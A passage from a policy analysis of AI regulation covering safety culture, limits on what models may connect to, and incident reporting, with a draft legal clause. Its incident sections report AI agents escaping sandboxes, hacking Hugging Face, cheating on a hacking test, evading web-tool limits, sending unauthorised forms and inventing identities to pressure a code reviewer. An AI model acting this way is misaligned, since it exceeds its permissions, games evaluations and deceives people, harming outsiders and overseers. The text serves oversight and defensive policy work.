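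This is evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially valuable release, even in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence that written frameworks do, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models, and industry leaders were due at the White House the next day.

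The reasons for the decision also fit poorly with OpenAI's published framework. The version METR compared in December 2025 tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception and overstepping instructions concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The European code lets companies include such tendencies in their risk tiers but does not require it. A developer could therefore set exact thresholds for every listed capability and still have no written rule covering the behavior that kept Astra off the market.

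In the statement that Beaumont reported, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no score or threshold. If OpenAI had released Astra in October as planned, nobody outside the company could have used that standard to show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

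## Requiring a safety culture

Without a clear written rule for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's decision must have depended largely on whether safety staff pressed their findings and whether executives accepted them. People who work with reactors and aircraft call the shared habits behind such decisions a safety culture. A legislature can't mandate good habits, but it can require working conditions that support them and authorize inspectors to look for signs of trouble.

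### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident by an expert group that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The term spread before it had an agreed definition, so the same group published one in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). An organisation has a safety culture if its attitudes and structure together ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

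The group argued that attitudes have visible effects, even though nobody can inspect an attitude itself. At a power station, these effects include the number of outstanding repairs, how long safety equipment is out of service, and how managers respond when staff worry about a delayed restart. An inspector can also ask whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available. The group expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added detailed questions to help organisations check. It meant these for self-examination, not as a yes-or-no checklist, because it thought good practices were not enough if people carried them out mechanically.

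The American version appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). The NRC expects leaders and staff to "emphasize safety over competing goals", and it lists nine traits of organisations that do. Leaders show their commitment to safety in their decisions. Staff find problems early and fix them, take personal responsibility, plan and control their work, keep learning, and communicate about safety. They can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, they treat one another with respect, and they question existing conditions instead of growing complacent. In one of the cases behind the policy, complacent security officers at a nuclear plant slept in a "ready room" during their shift.

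The policy statement is guidance, which the NRC said it could not enforce against plant owners. The agency also said it had not developed the traits for use in inspections. It could have started work on a binding rule but thought a statement would engage the industry better. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the agency for calling a positive safety culture important while taking no steps to require one.

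That criticism of the statement is fair, but it leaves out the inspections. The NRC revised its oversight of reactors in 2006 to address safety culture more fully, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page. The agency tracks how people and organisations perform and leaves companies to monitor their own values. This approach depends on inspectors spending time at the plants. The NRC (2026) approved a leaner oversight process in March, and its staff had estimated that the changes would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent.

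US federal regulations require some aviation companies to have a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*, 2015). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first applied this requirement to airlines. It extended the rule to aircraft manufacturers and others in 2024, partly because Congress had told it to (FAA, *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*, 2024). Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put their systems into operation.

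Under the rule, each company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over operations and controls their funding and staffing. It must state which managers may accept a safety risk, and give employees a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of those reports every six months. The duties vary with the size of the business, so a charter pilot who works entirely alone doesn't need a confidential reporting system.

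An inspector can easily check whether a manufacturer sent its summary. But the rule also requires a code of ethics that makes safety the organisation's "highest priority", and it is much less clear how anyone would prove a breach of that.

### What AI law asks for

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers addresses culture directly. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for managing risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The chapter gives seven examples of indicators:

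- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
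- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The list is sensible, but a signatory doesn't have to show every indicator, and the chapter doesn't specify a survey score or how often to run a survey. The code is also voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, could propose different arrangements.

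The European Commission's text is firmer on structure. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing risk, monitoring how the company manages it, and providing independent assurance, and must make the board or a similar body responsible for oversight. They must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter describes one arrangement in detail, and a company that adopts it, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. There is no such presumption for culture, so a company can be less sure that its culture is acceptable.

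American state law is narrower. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer's framework must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company keeps its other commitments. The ten required topics do not include a named safety officer, a separate risk office or an internal audit team, so a developer must have these only if its framework promises them. California also requires an anonymous channel through which employees who manage risk can raise concerns. In Illinois, the annual auditor must assess each large developer's internal controls from 2028.

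CSIS compared nine laws, bills and other texts and found four duties in all of them, but safety culture was not one. American proposals have tended to regulate parts of the organisation instead, such as the compliance officer in Anthropic's proposal. ARI's rule that a developer must halt during a dispute over a safeguard would also protect objecting staff from losing the argument simply because the release date arrives.

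### The parts a law can require

#### A named officer

The aviation rule and the European code each require a responsible person, but for different reasons. The accountable executive at an airline controls the budget, so nobody can excuse a failure by saying that the safety department lacked money. The risk officer under the European code must not run research or product development, so that the person checking a release has no sales target that depends on it. A company needs both people. If a law only requires a "responsible officer", the company may appoint a mid-level compliance manager who has neither control of the budget nor independence.

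#### Separate risk and audit functions

Banks call the usual arrangement "three lines of defence". At Alder, the invented large laboratory, the head of product would manage the risks that its products create. A chief risk officer with no product duties would monitor and challenge that work. Internal auditors would check both of them and report to a committee of the board.

The head of product keeps responsibility for safety because otherwise the product team might treat it as somebody else's job. But with several groups involved, each may assume another will catch a mistake. For this reason, the IAEA's advisers wanted clear reporting lines with few and simple interfaces, which a law that kept adding committees would undermine. Smaller companies can manage with less structure, and the European code lets them give oversight to a single board member.

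#### Authority to stop a release

A risk officer who can only advise is easy to ignore in the week of a launch. The European chapter's provisions on responsibility don't include a veto. Alder's rewritten framework gave its chief safety officer a veto that only the board could overrule. For such a veto to work, the law should also stop the chief executive from dismissing the officer or cutting the officer's pay without the board's approval. Otherwise the company can get round the veto by replacing the officer.

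An officer who will take the blame for any accident but get no credit for a useful product may use the veto too often. Publishing the reasons for each decision, including decisions to release, gives outsiders some way to judge whether the officer is too cautious or too lenient.

#### Protected time and staff

The IAEA's advisers wanted enough experienced people for safety work to proceed "without undue haste or pressure". An inspector can check this by comparing the testing a developer plans with the staff time it has. Suppose a full evaluation of one Alder model takes 24 person-weeks, and Alder plans 12 releases next year. Alder needs 288 person-weeks of testing, but its five evaluators each work 46 weeks a year, which gives 230. Unless Alder hires someone or drops some releases, the team will have to cut about a fifth of the work, even if nobody intended that.

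Computing power can run short in the same way, since safety tests use chips that the company could use to train models or serve customers. A law could require the company to set aside staff and computing time for safety testing of each planned release, and to report to the board whenever it uses them for something else. That seems better than requiring a fixed percentage of the budget, which would soon be too high for some companies and too low for others.

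#### Training and near misses

Safety training should cover the decisions employees face in their work. An Alder engineer needs to know who can stop a release and what to do when a test result looks wrong. A short exercise can check whether engineers know this, which a record of who watched a training video doesn't show.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose a fault turns off Alder's filter against weapons requests for two hours. No alarm goes off, but nobody happens to make such a request. A review might reveal why the alarm failed to go off. Under the European code, a near miss can be grounds for updating the risk report on a model, and companies must include relevant near-miss data when they report a serious incident.

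People report near misses only if they expect fair treatment. The IAEA's advisers recommended treating errors mainly as something to learn from and reserving discipline for repeated failures or gross negligence. They warned against punishment that encourages people to hide mistakes. The aviation rule similarly requires each company to define unacceptable behaviour in advance, so employees can know before filing a report whether it might lead to discipline.

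### How an inspector judges culture

Judging a safety culture thoroughly takes a lot of work, as a review of Boeing shows. After two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law under which the FAA appointed a panel of experts, according to Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds*. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes the panel's work, which ran from March 2023 to February 2024. One team analysed more than 100 procedures and policies, and another studied seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. The panel held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people from Boeing and the FAA.

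Surveys reach the most people, but staff may doubt that their answers are anonymous. Interviews can uncover things that a questionnaire doesn't cover, but the company can prepare people for them. Some Boeing interviewees mentioned that the company's legal department had given a briefing beforehand, and some panel members had the impression that employees were treating the review as an audit. An inspector should therefore choose the interviewees and speak to them without a company representative in the room.

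The third method is to trace past concerns. The inspector picks reports that employees filed months ago and follows each one through emails, meeting notes and test records to see what changed. This is probably the hardest evidence to stage, because most of the records date from before the company knew which cases the inspector would choose.

Suppose Alder has 2,000 employees and gives an inspector five encouraging figures.

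| Indicator | Alder's figure | What it could hide | What the inspector should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | 91 percent of 1,200 respondents are comfortable raising concerns | Only 12 of the 30 respondents on the evaluation team agree, and 800 employees didn't answer | Ask for results by team and interview people who didn't respond |
| Concerns filed | 24 this year, down from 60 | Staff have stopped trusting the system, or they tell their managers and nobody records it | Ask staff about concerns they raised in person, then look for them in the records |
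| Concerns closed | 23 of 24 within 30 days | Managers closed some without fixing anything | Trace a sample from first report to final change |
| Training | 99 percent of staff completed the course | People clicked through without learning who can stop a release | Give a few engineers a realistic problem and ask what they would do |
| Releases delayed for safety | 3 of 12 | All three were minor products, and the risk officer no longer objects to major ones | Compare the officer's private notes with the decisions on major releases |

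The evaluation team is the group most likely to notice a dangerous model, but it is so small that its answers have little effect on the survey average. If all 30 of its respondents had been comfortable raising concerns, the company-wide figure would have risen only from 91 to 92.5 percent.

In March, one of the 24 concerns came from an evaluator, who reported that a hacking test reused problems from the model's training data, which would make the result unreliable. Nine days later, the manager in charge of the launch closed the report with the note "discussed with team". The test records show no change, and Alder released the model two weeks after that. Alder counts this in its figures as a concern that an employee felt able to raise and that the company dealt with quickly.

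An inspector can find a pattern like this without tracing every report. If managers had closed 6 of the 24 concerns without dealing with them, a random sample of 10 would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the 6. If they had closed only one that way, the chance would be about 42 percent. The inspector still needs the interviews, because a sample of filed reports can't include concerns that employees were too afraid to file.

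### Culture on paper

The main objection to regulating culture is that a company will respond with paperwork, the box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues warned about. Much of what the panel found at Boeing fits that worry.

After the crashes, Boeing created a board committee on safety, appointed a chief safety officer and set up a portal called Speak Up for confidential reports. In 2020 the FAA accepted the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft division. But the FAA panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. To the panel, Boeing's safety documents seemed to focus on complying with official requirements, and they did not help average employees understand their roles. When Boeing revised its main safety manual, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

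Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up and preferred to raise concerns with their managers, but those concerns did not always reach the safety system. Boeing counted how many people finished their safety training but did not measure their competence. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual incentive award for 2022. The panel found some progress, including better training and a programme in which employees taught safety principles to their colleagues. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but that there was "more work to do", according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*.

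More than 1,000 Boeing employees carry out inspections and approve designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries, a position similar to that of evaluators in an AI laboratory. The company had moved them into a separate organisation to protect their independence. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. Some of the engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An AI developer could likewise move its evaluators into a separate team while the head of product still decided their bonuses.

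Boeing's case does not clearly show that a legal requirement failed, however, because the rule on safety management systems did not yet bind manufacturers. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal system and would prefer voluntary adoption. In a 2015 settlement it promised to introduce one, which the agency then accepted through a voluntary programme. So a company can have a safety culture that exists only on paper even without a binding rule, and leaving the matter to industry does not prevent this. Congress ordered the review, and without that order the public would probably know much less about the gap between Boeing's documents and practice in its workplaces.

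The case shows that a regulator should not accept a safety system based on its documents alone. But many of the panel's findings concern missing conditions that a law could require. The table gives examples of how an AI law might require them.

| What the panel found at Boeing | What an AI law could require | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Managers could end up investigating reports from within their own reporting chain | Someone outside the reporting chain must investigate | The investigator's place on the organisation chart |
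| Employees did not always learn what happened to their reports | The company must answer each report within 30 days | No answer by the deadline |
| Concerns that employees raised with managers did not always enter the safety system | Managers must record every safety concern, including spoken ones | An email or witness showing a concern that nobody recorded |
| Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors | The risk office must decide evaluators' pay and assignments | A product manager's signature on a pay decision |
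| Boeing counted completed courses but not competence | Evaluators must pass a practical exercise before they approve a model | An approval by someone who hasn't passed |

A company could still comply in bad faith, for example by answering every report on day 29 with a meaningless paragraph, so inspectors would have to read some of the answers. But meaningless answers would be harder to sustain than a false statement about the company's values, because each would go to an employee who knew about the original problem.

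Fines should depend on missing conditions like these, not on survey results. If a low score cost Alder money, its managers would have a reason to pressure staff to answer favorably, and the survey would lose its value as a warning. Regulators should instead treat a low score as a reason to inspect the company more closely. The law should still punish a company that falsifies a survey or retaliates against people for answering honestly.

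Such duties cannot fix some of Boeing's problems. Many employees doubted that the new safety programme would last, and experienced people were leaving faster than the company replaced them. A law can make a company record concerns, but employees will trust the process only after they have seen it work for their colleagues, which may take years.

The regulator also needs skilled staff and a sound culture of its own. Schuett and colleagues assumed that AI regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. The experts who led the drafting of the European code wanted the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The FAA panel doubted that the agency could effectively oversee Boeing's safety management system. FAA staff also told the panel that their managers had sometimes overruled the agency's oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting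 the team.

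## Restricting what a model may be connected to

Connection restrictions limit which networks, tools, accounts, machines and other AI systems a model can reach. Even good managers and independent evaluators can misjudge what a model will do, and these restrictions reduce the harm from such a mistake. They matter most for agents, which are models that act through software, for example by running programs or filling in web forms.

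A model can gain connections during training, testing, internal deployment or public release.

| Connection | When it usually arises | Why people want it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | All four stages | Looking things up, downloading software | The agent attacks or deceives outsiders |
| Code execution | All four stages | Writing and checking programs | The agent uses the machine to attack others |
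| Credentials and accounts | Mostly internal deployment and public release | Sending email, buying things, updating a website | The agent acts with a real person's authority |
| Other AI agents | All four stages | Dividing up long tasks | Agents pass on bad instructions or share ways round the rules |
| The developer's research machines | Training, testing and internal deployment | Running the model, or having it help with research | The agent tampers with tests or copies the model |
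| Critical infrastructure | Public release, through a customer | Balancing a power grid, treating water | An error cuts off a city's supply |
| Weapons | Public release or a government contract | Finding targets faster | The agent contributes to a mistaken attack |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. A research model built only for internal use was mainly responsible for the break-in, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

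The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. But agents reached the internet and left messages for one another, although they were meant to work separately. Then they looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

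How long the incident lasted depends on whether one counts only the attack on Hugging Face or also the agents' unintended internet access. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI's own timeline shows an agent with unintended internet access on 26 May, during training. The company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 54 days later, though the agents did not have access for that whole time.

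According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in without outside help, several days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the cause. OpenAI says that an alert about its own systems led it to start investigating on 19 July, and that a day later it connected its tests to the break-in and told Hugging Face. According to California's complaint, however, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

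OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the break-in. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the extent of the problem. They had the known faults fixed, and testing resumed. By 8 July, agents were accessing the internet again. OpenAI also had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning, but had not run them on this test. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

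The agents persisted partly because many tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had got it.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. So a law that covers only released products would miss the stage at which this model was most dangerous.

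### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by saying every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Other testers have also had trouble, but for different reasons.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted to test what the models could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project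 and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

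Anthropic has run tests with internet connections it didn't know about. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put it online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that this search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A reliable record of which tests were online would have made much of this work unnecessary.

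On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, some during tests and some during its everyday use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Police in Philadelphia had received a false tip about a murder.

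Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The access will stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic itself therefore decides when this condition is met.

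### What the law already restricts

None of the three American state laws lists what a model may be connected to or specifies how to isolate a model under test. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight, and New York and Illinois have the same requirement. Whether California could fine Alder, the hypothetical large laboratory, for connecting a hacking test to the internet would depend on what Alder's framework promised. By KQED's reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident.

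The White House told AI companies in October that they must report and repair such incidents and add safeguards against a repeat. It did not specify the safeguards or, as Curi and colleagues point out, any penalty for a company that refuses.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to regulating connections. When signatories look for sources of risk, they must consider a model's access to infrastructure and to tools, including other AI models. The code's security measures include sandboxing models to protect against sabotage or theft by insiders or by the models themselves. The EU AI Act also lists the tools a model can use among the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk. The code and the Act give the AI Office grounds to ask about a connection, but neither specifies which connections a developer must cut. Much of the code's security chapter is also meant to prevent theft of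 the model rather than to protect outsiders from it, which was the need in July.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, depends largely on intent, so it is poorly suited to cases where a company's agents break in without any employee intending it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have violated the act.

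Laws on AI in critical infrastructure mostly regulate whoever uses the AI there. The EU AI Act allows AI systems to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, but classes them as high-risk. Under the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed, a human overseer must be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or something similar. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 also permits AI systems to control critical infrastructure, with much lighter requirements. The operator must have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards.

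The limits on weapons are mostly statements of government policy. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. For conventional weapons, a 2023 Pentagon directive required designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which leaves much room for autonomy. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

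### Choosing a legal form

A flat ban works when a connection has almost no legitimate use and everyone can recognise it, as with giving a model the final decision on a nuclear launch. Internet access does not meet these conditions, because search assistants need it.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, relies much more on bans. It would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves or develops other AI. It also seems intended to prohibit AI whose developer cannot make a robust safety case about its dangerous abilities, although a stray negative in the text reverses the meaning. The proposal would also ban AI systems from escaping their designated environment. The regulator could forbid access to outside systems, even access the developer had authorised, when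 it considered the degree or scope of that access unsafe.

These prohibitions would also apply below the proposal's computation thresholds, so they would bind Birch, the invented newcomer with the small but capable model. Cedar would have to stop using its model to help design the next one.

The ban on escape would have made OpenAI's failure in July unlawful without proof of a broken promise. But OpenAI already intended to prevent an escape, so it wouldn't have learned from the ban what to do differently. The power over authorised connections is more useful in that respect because a regulator could have used it to stop a test like AISI's before it began. However, developers would struggle to predict which connections the regulator would reject.

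ControlAI proposes licences alongside its bans. A developer would need one to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Companies building applications on a licensed model would have to declare each application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the application was substantially similar to one already licensed and added no significant capability. A legislature could license individual connections in the same way. The main advantage is that someone who isn't trying to launch a product would decide whether to allow each connection.

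Licensing every connection would be difficult because customers may connect a coding agent to thousands of tools. A regulator that had to approve each one would either cause delays or approve applications without reading them. Licensing makes more sense for connections to a power grid or a water system, where the operator already answers to a regulator and changes its equipment slowly.

For training and testing, the better default is no access, with recorded exceptions. AISI has adopted a version of this rule, and its staff must now justify internet access for a test. The rule takes little effort to follow, and it would have exposed Anthropic's misconfigured tests as soon as somebody compared the record with the network traffic. But staff may copy the same justification from one form to the next, so exceptions should expire. An expiry date would also have forced AISI to reconsider its old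 judgement about open access.

Human approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo. Requiring it for every action would be safer in theory, but there can be too many to review carefully. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the July attack. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer would need over 94 hours to check them, and would probably stop paying attention within the first hour. Reviewers also need to see the action itself, because an agent's description of it may be false, as the attempt to deceive the code reviewer in AISI's test showed.

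### Disconnecting and shutting down

All these rules can fail, so a developer also needs a way to disconnect a model. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down fully.

CSIS offers a better explanation than Newsom's veto message for why later bills dropped this duty. The "kill switch" was one of the vetoed bill's most controversial provisions, went well beyond anything EU negotiators had considered for the AI Act, and had little support among the companies and others whose views shape state bills. The bills that did become law mostly mirror what the industry was already doing. In the passage of the veto message that KQED quotes, Newsom instead criticises the bill for covering only the most expensive and large-scale models, which could give the public a false sense of security.

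A broad shutdown duty would also have threatened anyone who released a model for free download, because a developer can't switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. SB 1047 narrowed the duty to copies that the developer controlled, and required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. These changes answered much of the objection, but the duty did not cover a copy that had already escaped the developer's control.

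The case for a narrower duty to disconnect has strengthened since July, because companies now do something similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

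An agent can do a lot in the half hour OpenAI gives its responders. If the agents spread their 17,000 actions evenly over two and a half days, they took nearly five a minute, or about 140 in half an hour. The law should therefore require an automatic cut-off for severe cases, with people deciding afterwards whether to reconnect the agent. False alarms would interrupt useful work, but in a test that usually means losing a run. Cutting off an agent managing a hospital's supplies could do more harm than leaving it connected, so the operator needs a manual system ready to take over.

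Disconnecting an agent also does not remove what it has already left on outside systems. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The duty has to include finding and removing such material.

### A model clause

The following draft combines a default of no access with human approval and a duty to disconnect. The time limits are only illustrations.

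1. A frontier developer must not let a model in training, testing or internal deployment exchange data with any system outside its sandbox, directly or through another system, unless a current entry in the developer's connection register allows it.
2. Each entry names the model, the connection, the monitoring in place and the reason why a closed substitute won't do. Someone outside the project signs the entry, which expires after 90 days.
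3. The developer tests the isolation before each new series of runs. No single fault may be enough to open an unlisted connection.
4. A person approves each action that spends money, sends a form to a public body, publishes anything or changes a live system.
5. The developer's systems cut all of a model's connections automatically when they detect an unlisted one. The developer removes anything the model left outside. Work resumes only after the person who signs register entries has accepted a written explanation of the cause.
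6. A product for customers starts with access only to the files the customer selects. The customer, instead of the register, authorises further connections. Paragraphs 4 and 5 still apply.

#### A hacking evaluation

Suppose Alder wants to run 10,000 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, and its agents need to install common software packages. If Alder copies the packages into the sandbox beforehand, it needs no register entry. If the agents fetch them from a shared internal service that is itself online, that counts under paragraph 1 as a connection to the internet through another system. OpenAI's sandboxes had such a service in July. Alder would need a register entry for the service and, under paragraph 3, a second barrier in case it failed.

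The second barrier could greatly reduce the number of failures. If one barrier fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, Alder should expect 10 failures in 10,000 attempts. Adding a second barrier that fails independently at the same rate would lower the expected number to 0.01. The real improvement would be smaller, because agents search for weaknesses and the two barriers may share one. Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted the same principle and is building controls so that compromising one service isn't enough to give an agent internet access.

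The clause might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents used previously unknown flaws. But it would have applied in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw forbidden internet access. The company would have had to stop the affected runs until someone outside the project accepted an explanation. In July, OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and restarted without understanding the rest.

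An offline test is less realistic, which can make the public less safe. Under the invented framework from earlier, Alder has to pass a filter test before release if its model takes over a test network in at least 3 of 20 attempts. Suppose the model succeeds 4 times when it can search for technical documentation and twice when it can't. An offline test would put it below the threshold, and Alder would release it without the filter test to customers who have internet access.

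Alder could reduce this problem by giving the agents a saved copy of the relevant websites, or by registering a connection that lets them read approved pages without sending anything out. AISI is building fine-grained controls for the same purpose. But a saved copy goes out of date, and read-only access is hard to guarantee because even a request for a web page can carry a message. If doubt remains, Alder should set a lower threshold for offline tests, which seems better than opening the connection to get a more accurate score.

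#### A commercial coding agent

Suppose an engineer at Birch uses Alder's coding agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. At first the agent can access only the shop's code. The engineer then lets it use a software package site and a test database of made-up orders. The agent runs 300 commands in one hour, and paragraph 4 requires the engineer to approve only the last, which puts the repaired page on the live site. Approving all 300 at 20 seconds each would have taken an hour and 40 minutes.

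While reading old files, the agent finds a password for the real customer database. Under paragraph 6, finding a password isn't permission to use it, so the product must cut the agent off if it tries to log in. This will sometimes be a nuisance, such as when the password is for the practice database, which the engineer forgot to list.

If customers are interrupted this way often enough, they will authorise everything at the start, as many people do with phone permissions. A legislature could forbid that, but it would then be deciding how every software company arranges its work. It could instead require the product to make narrow permissions as easy to grant as broad ones, and leave stricter limits to the regulators of sectors such as banking and power.

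#### Connections that the definition misses

The phrase "directly or through another system" is the most important part of the clause, and lawyers would argue about it. Without it, a developer could truthfully report that a sandbox had no internet connection even if the service next to it had one. Claude's use of link-shortening services shows how an agent can make a limited tool less limited without opening a connection that would appear on a network diagram.

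A very broad reading of the phrase, though, would cover almost everything. If an offline model writes a report and a researcher emails it to a colleague, data from the model has reached the internet through another system. The clause should exclude cases in which a person knowingly passes data on, or Alder would need a register entry for every such email.

That exclusion creates a gap, because an agent can also reach other machines through people. In AISI's test, an agent that was already online sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. An offline agent could try the same with the developer's staff, the only people it can reach, by writing a program that looks helpful and asking someone to run it on another machine. "Knowingly" therefore has to mean that the person understood what the program would do, and Alder would need to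 require staff to inspect anything a model under test asks them to run.

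## Reporting safety incidents and protecting employees who report them

In July 2026, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was. According to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, it suspected a leading AI laboratory, but only OpenAI's own investigation confirmed this. When companies have a legal duty to report incidents, disclosure of such information depends less on their willingness to share it.

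The duty to report safety incidents has five steps. Suppose a test model at Alder, the invented large laboratory, logs in to a stranger's server. Someone at Alder has to detect the login and decide whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. Alder must then notify the right authority before a deadline and investigate the cause. Finally, someone decides what to publish and what to keep confidential.

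The American state laws deal mainly with notification. They don't require any particular kind of monitoring, although a large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them.

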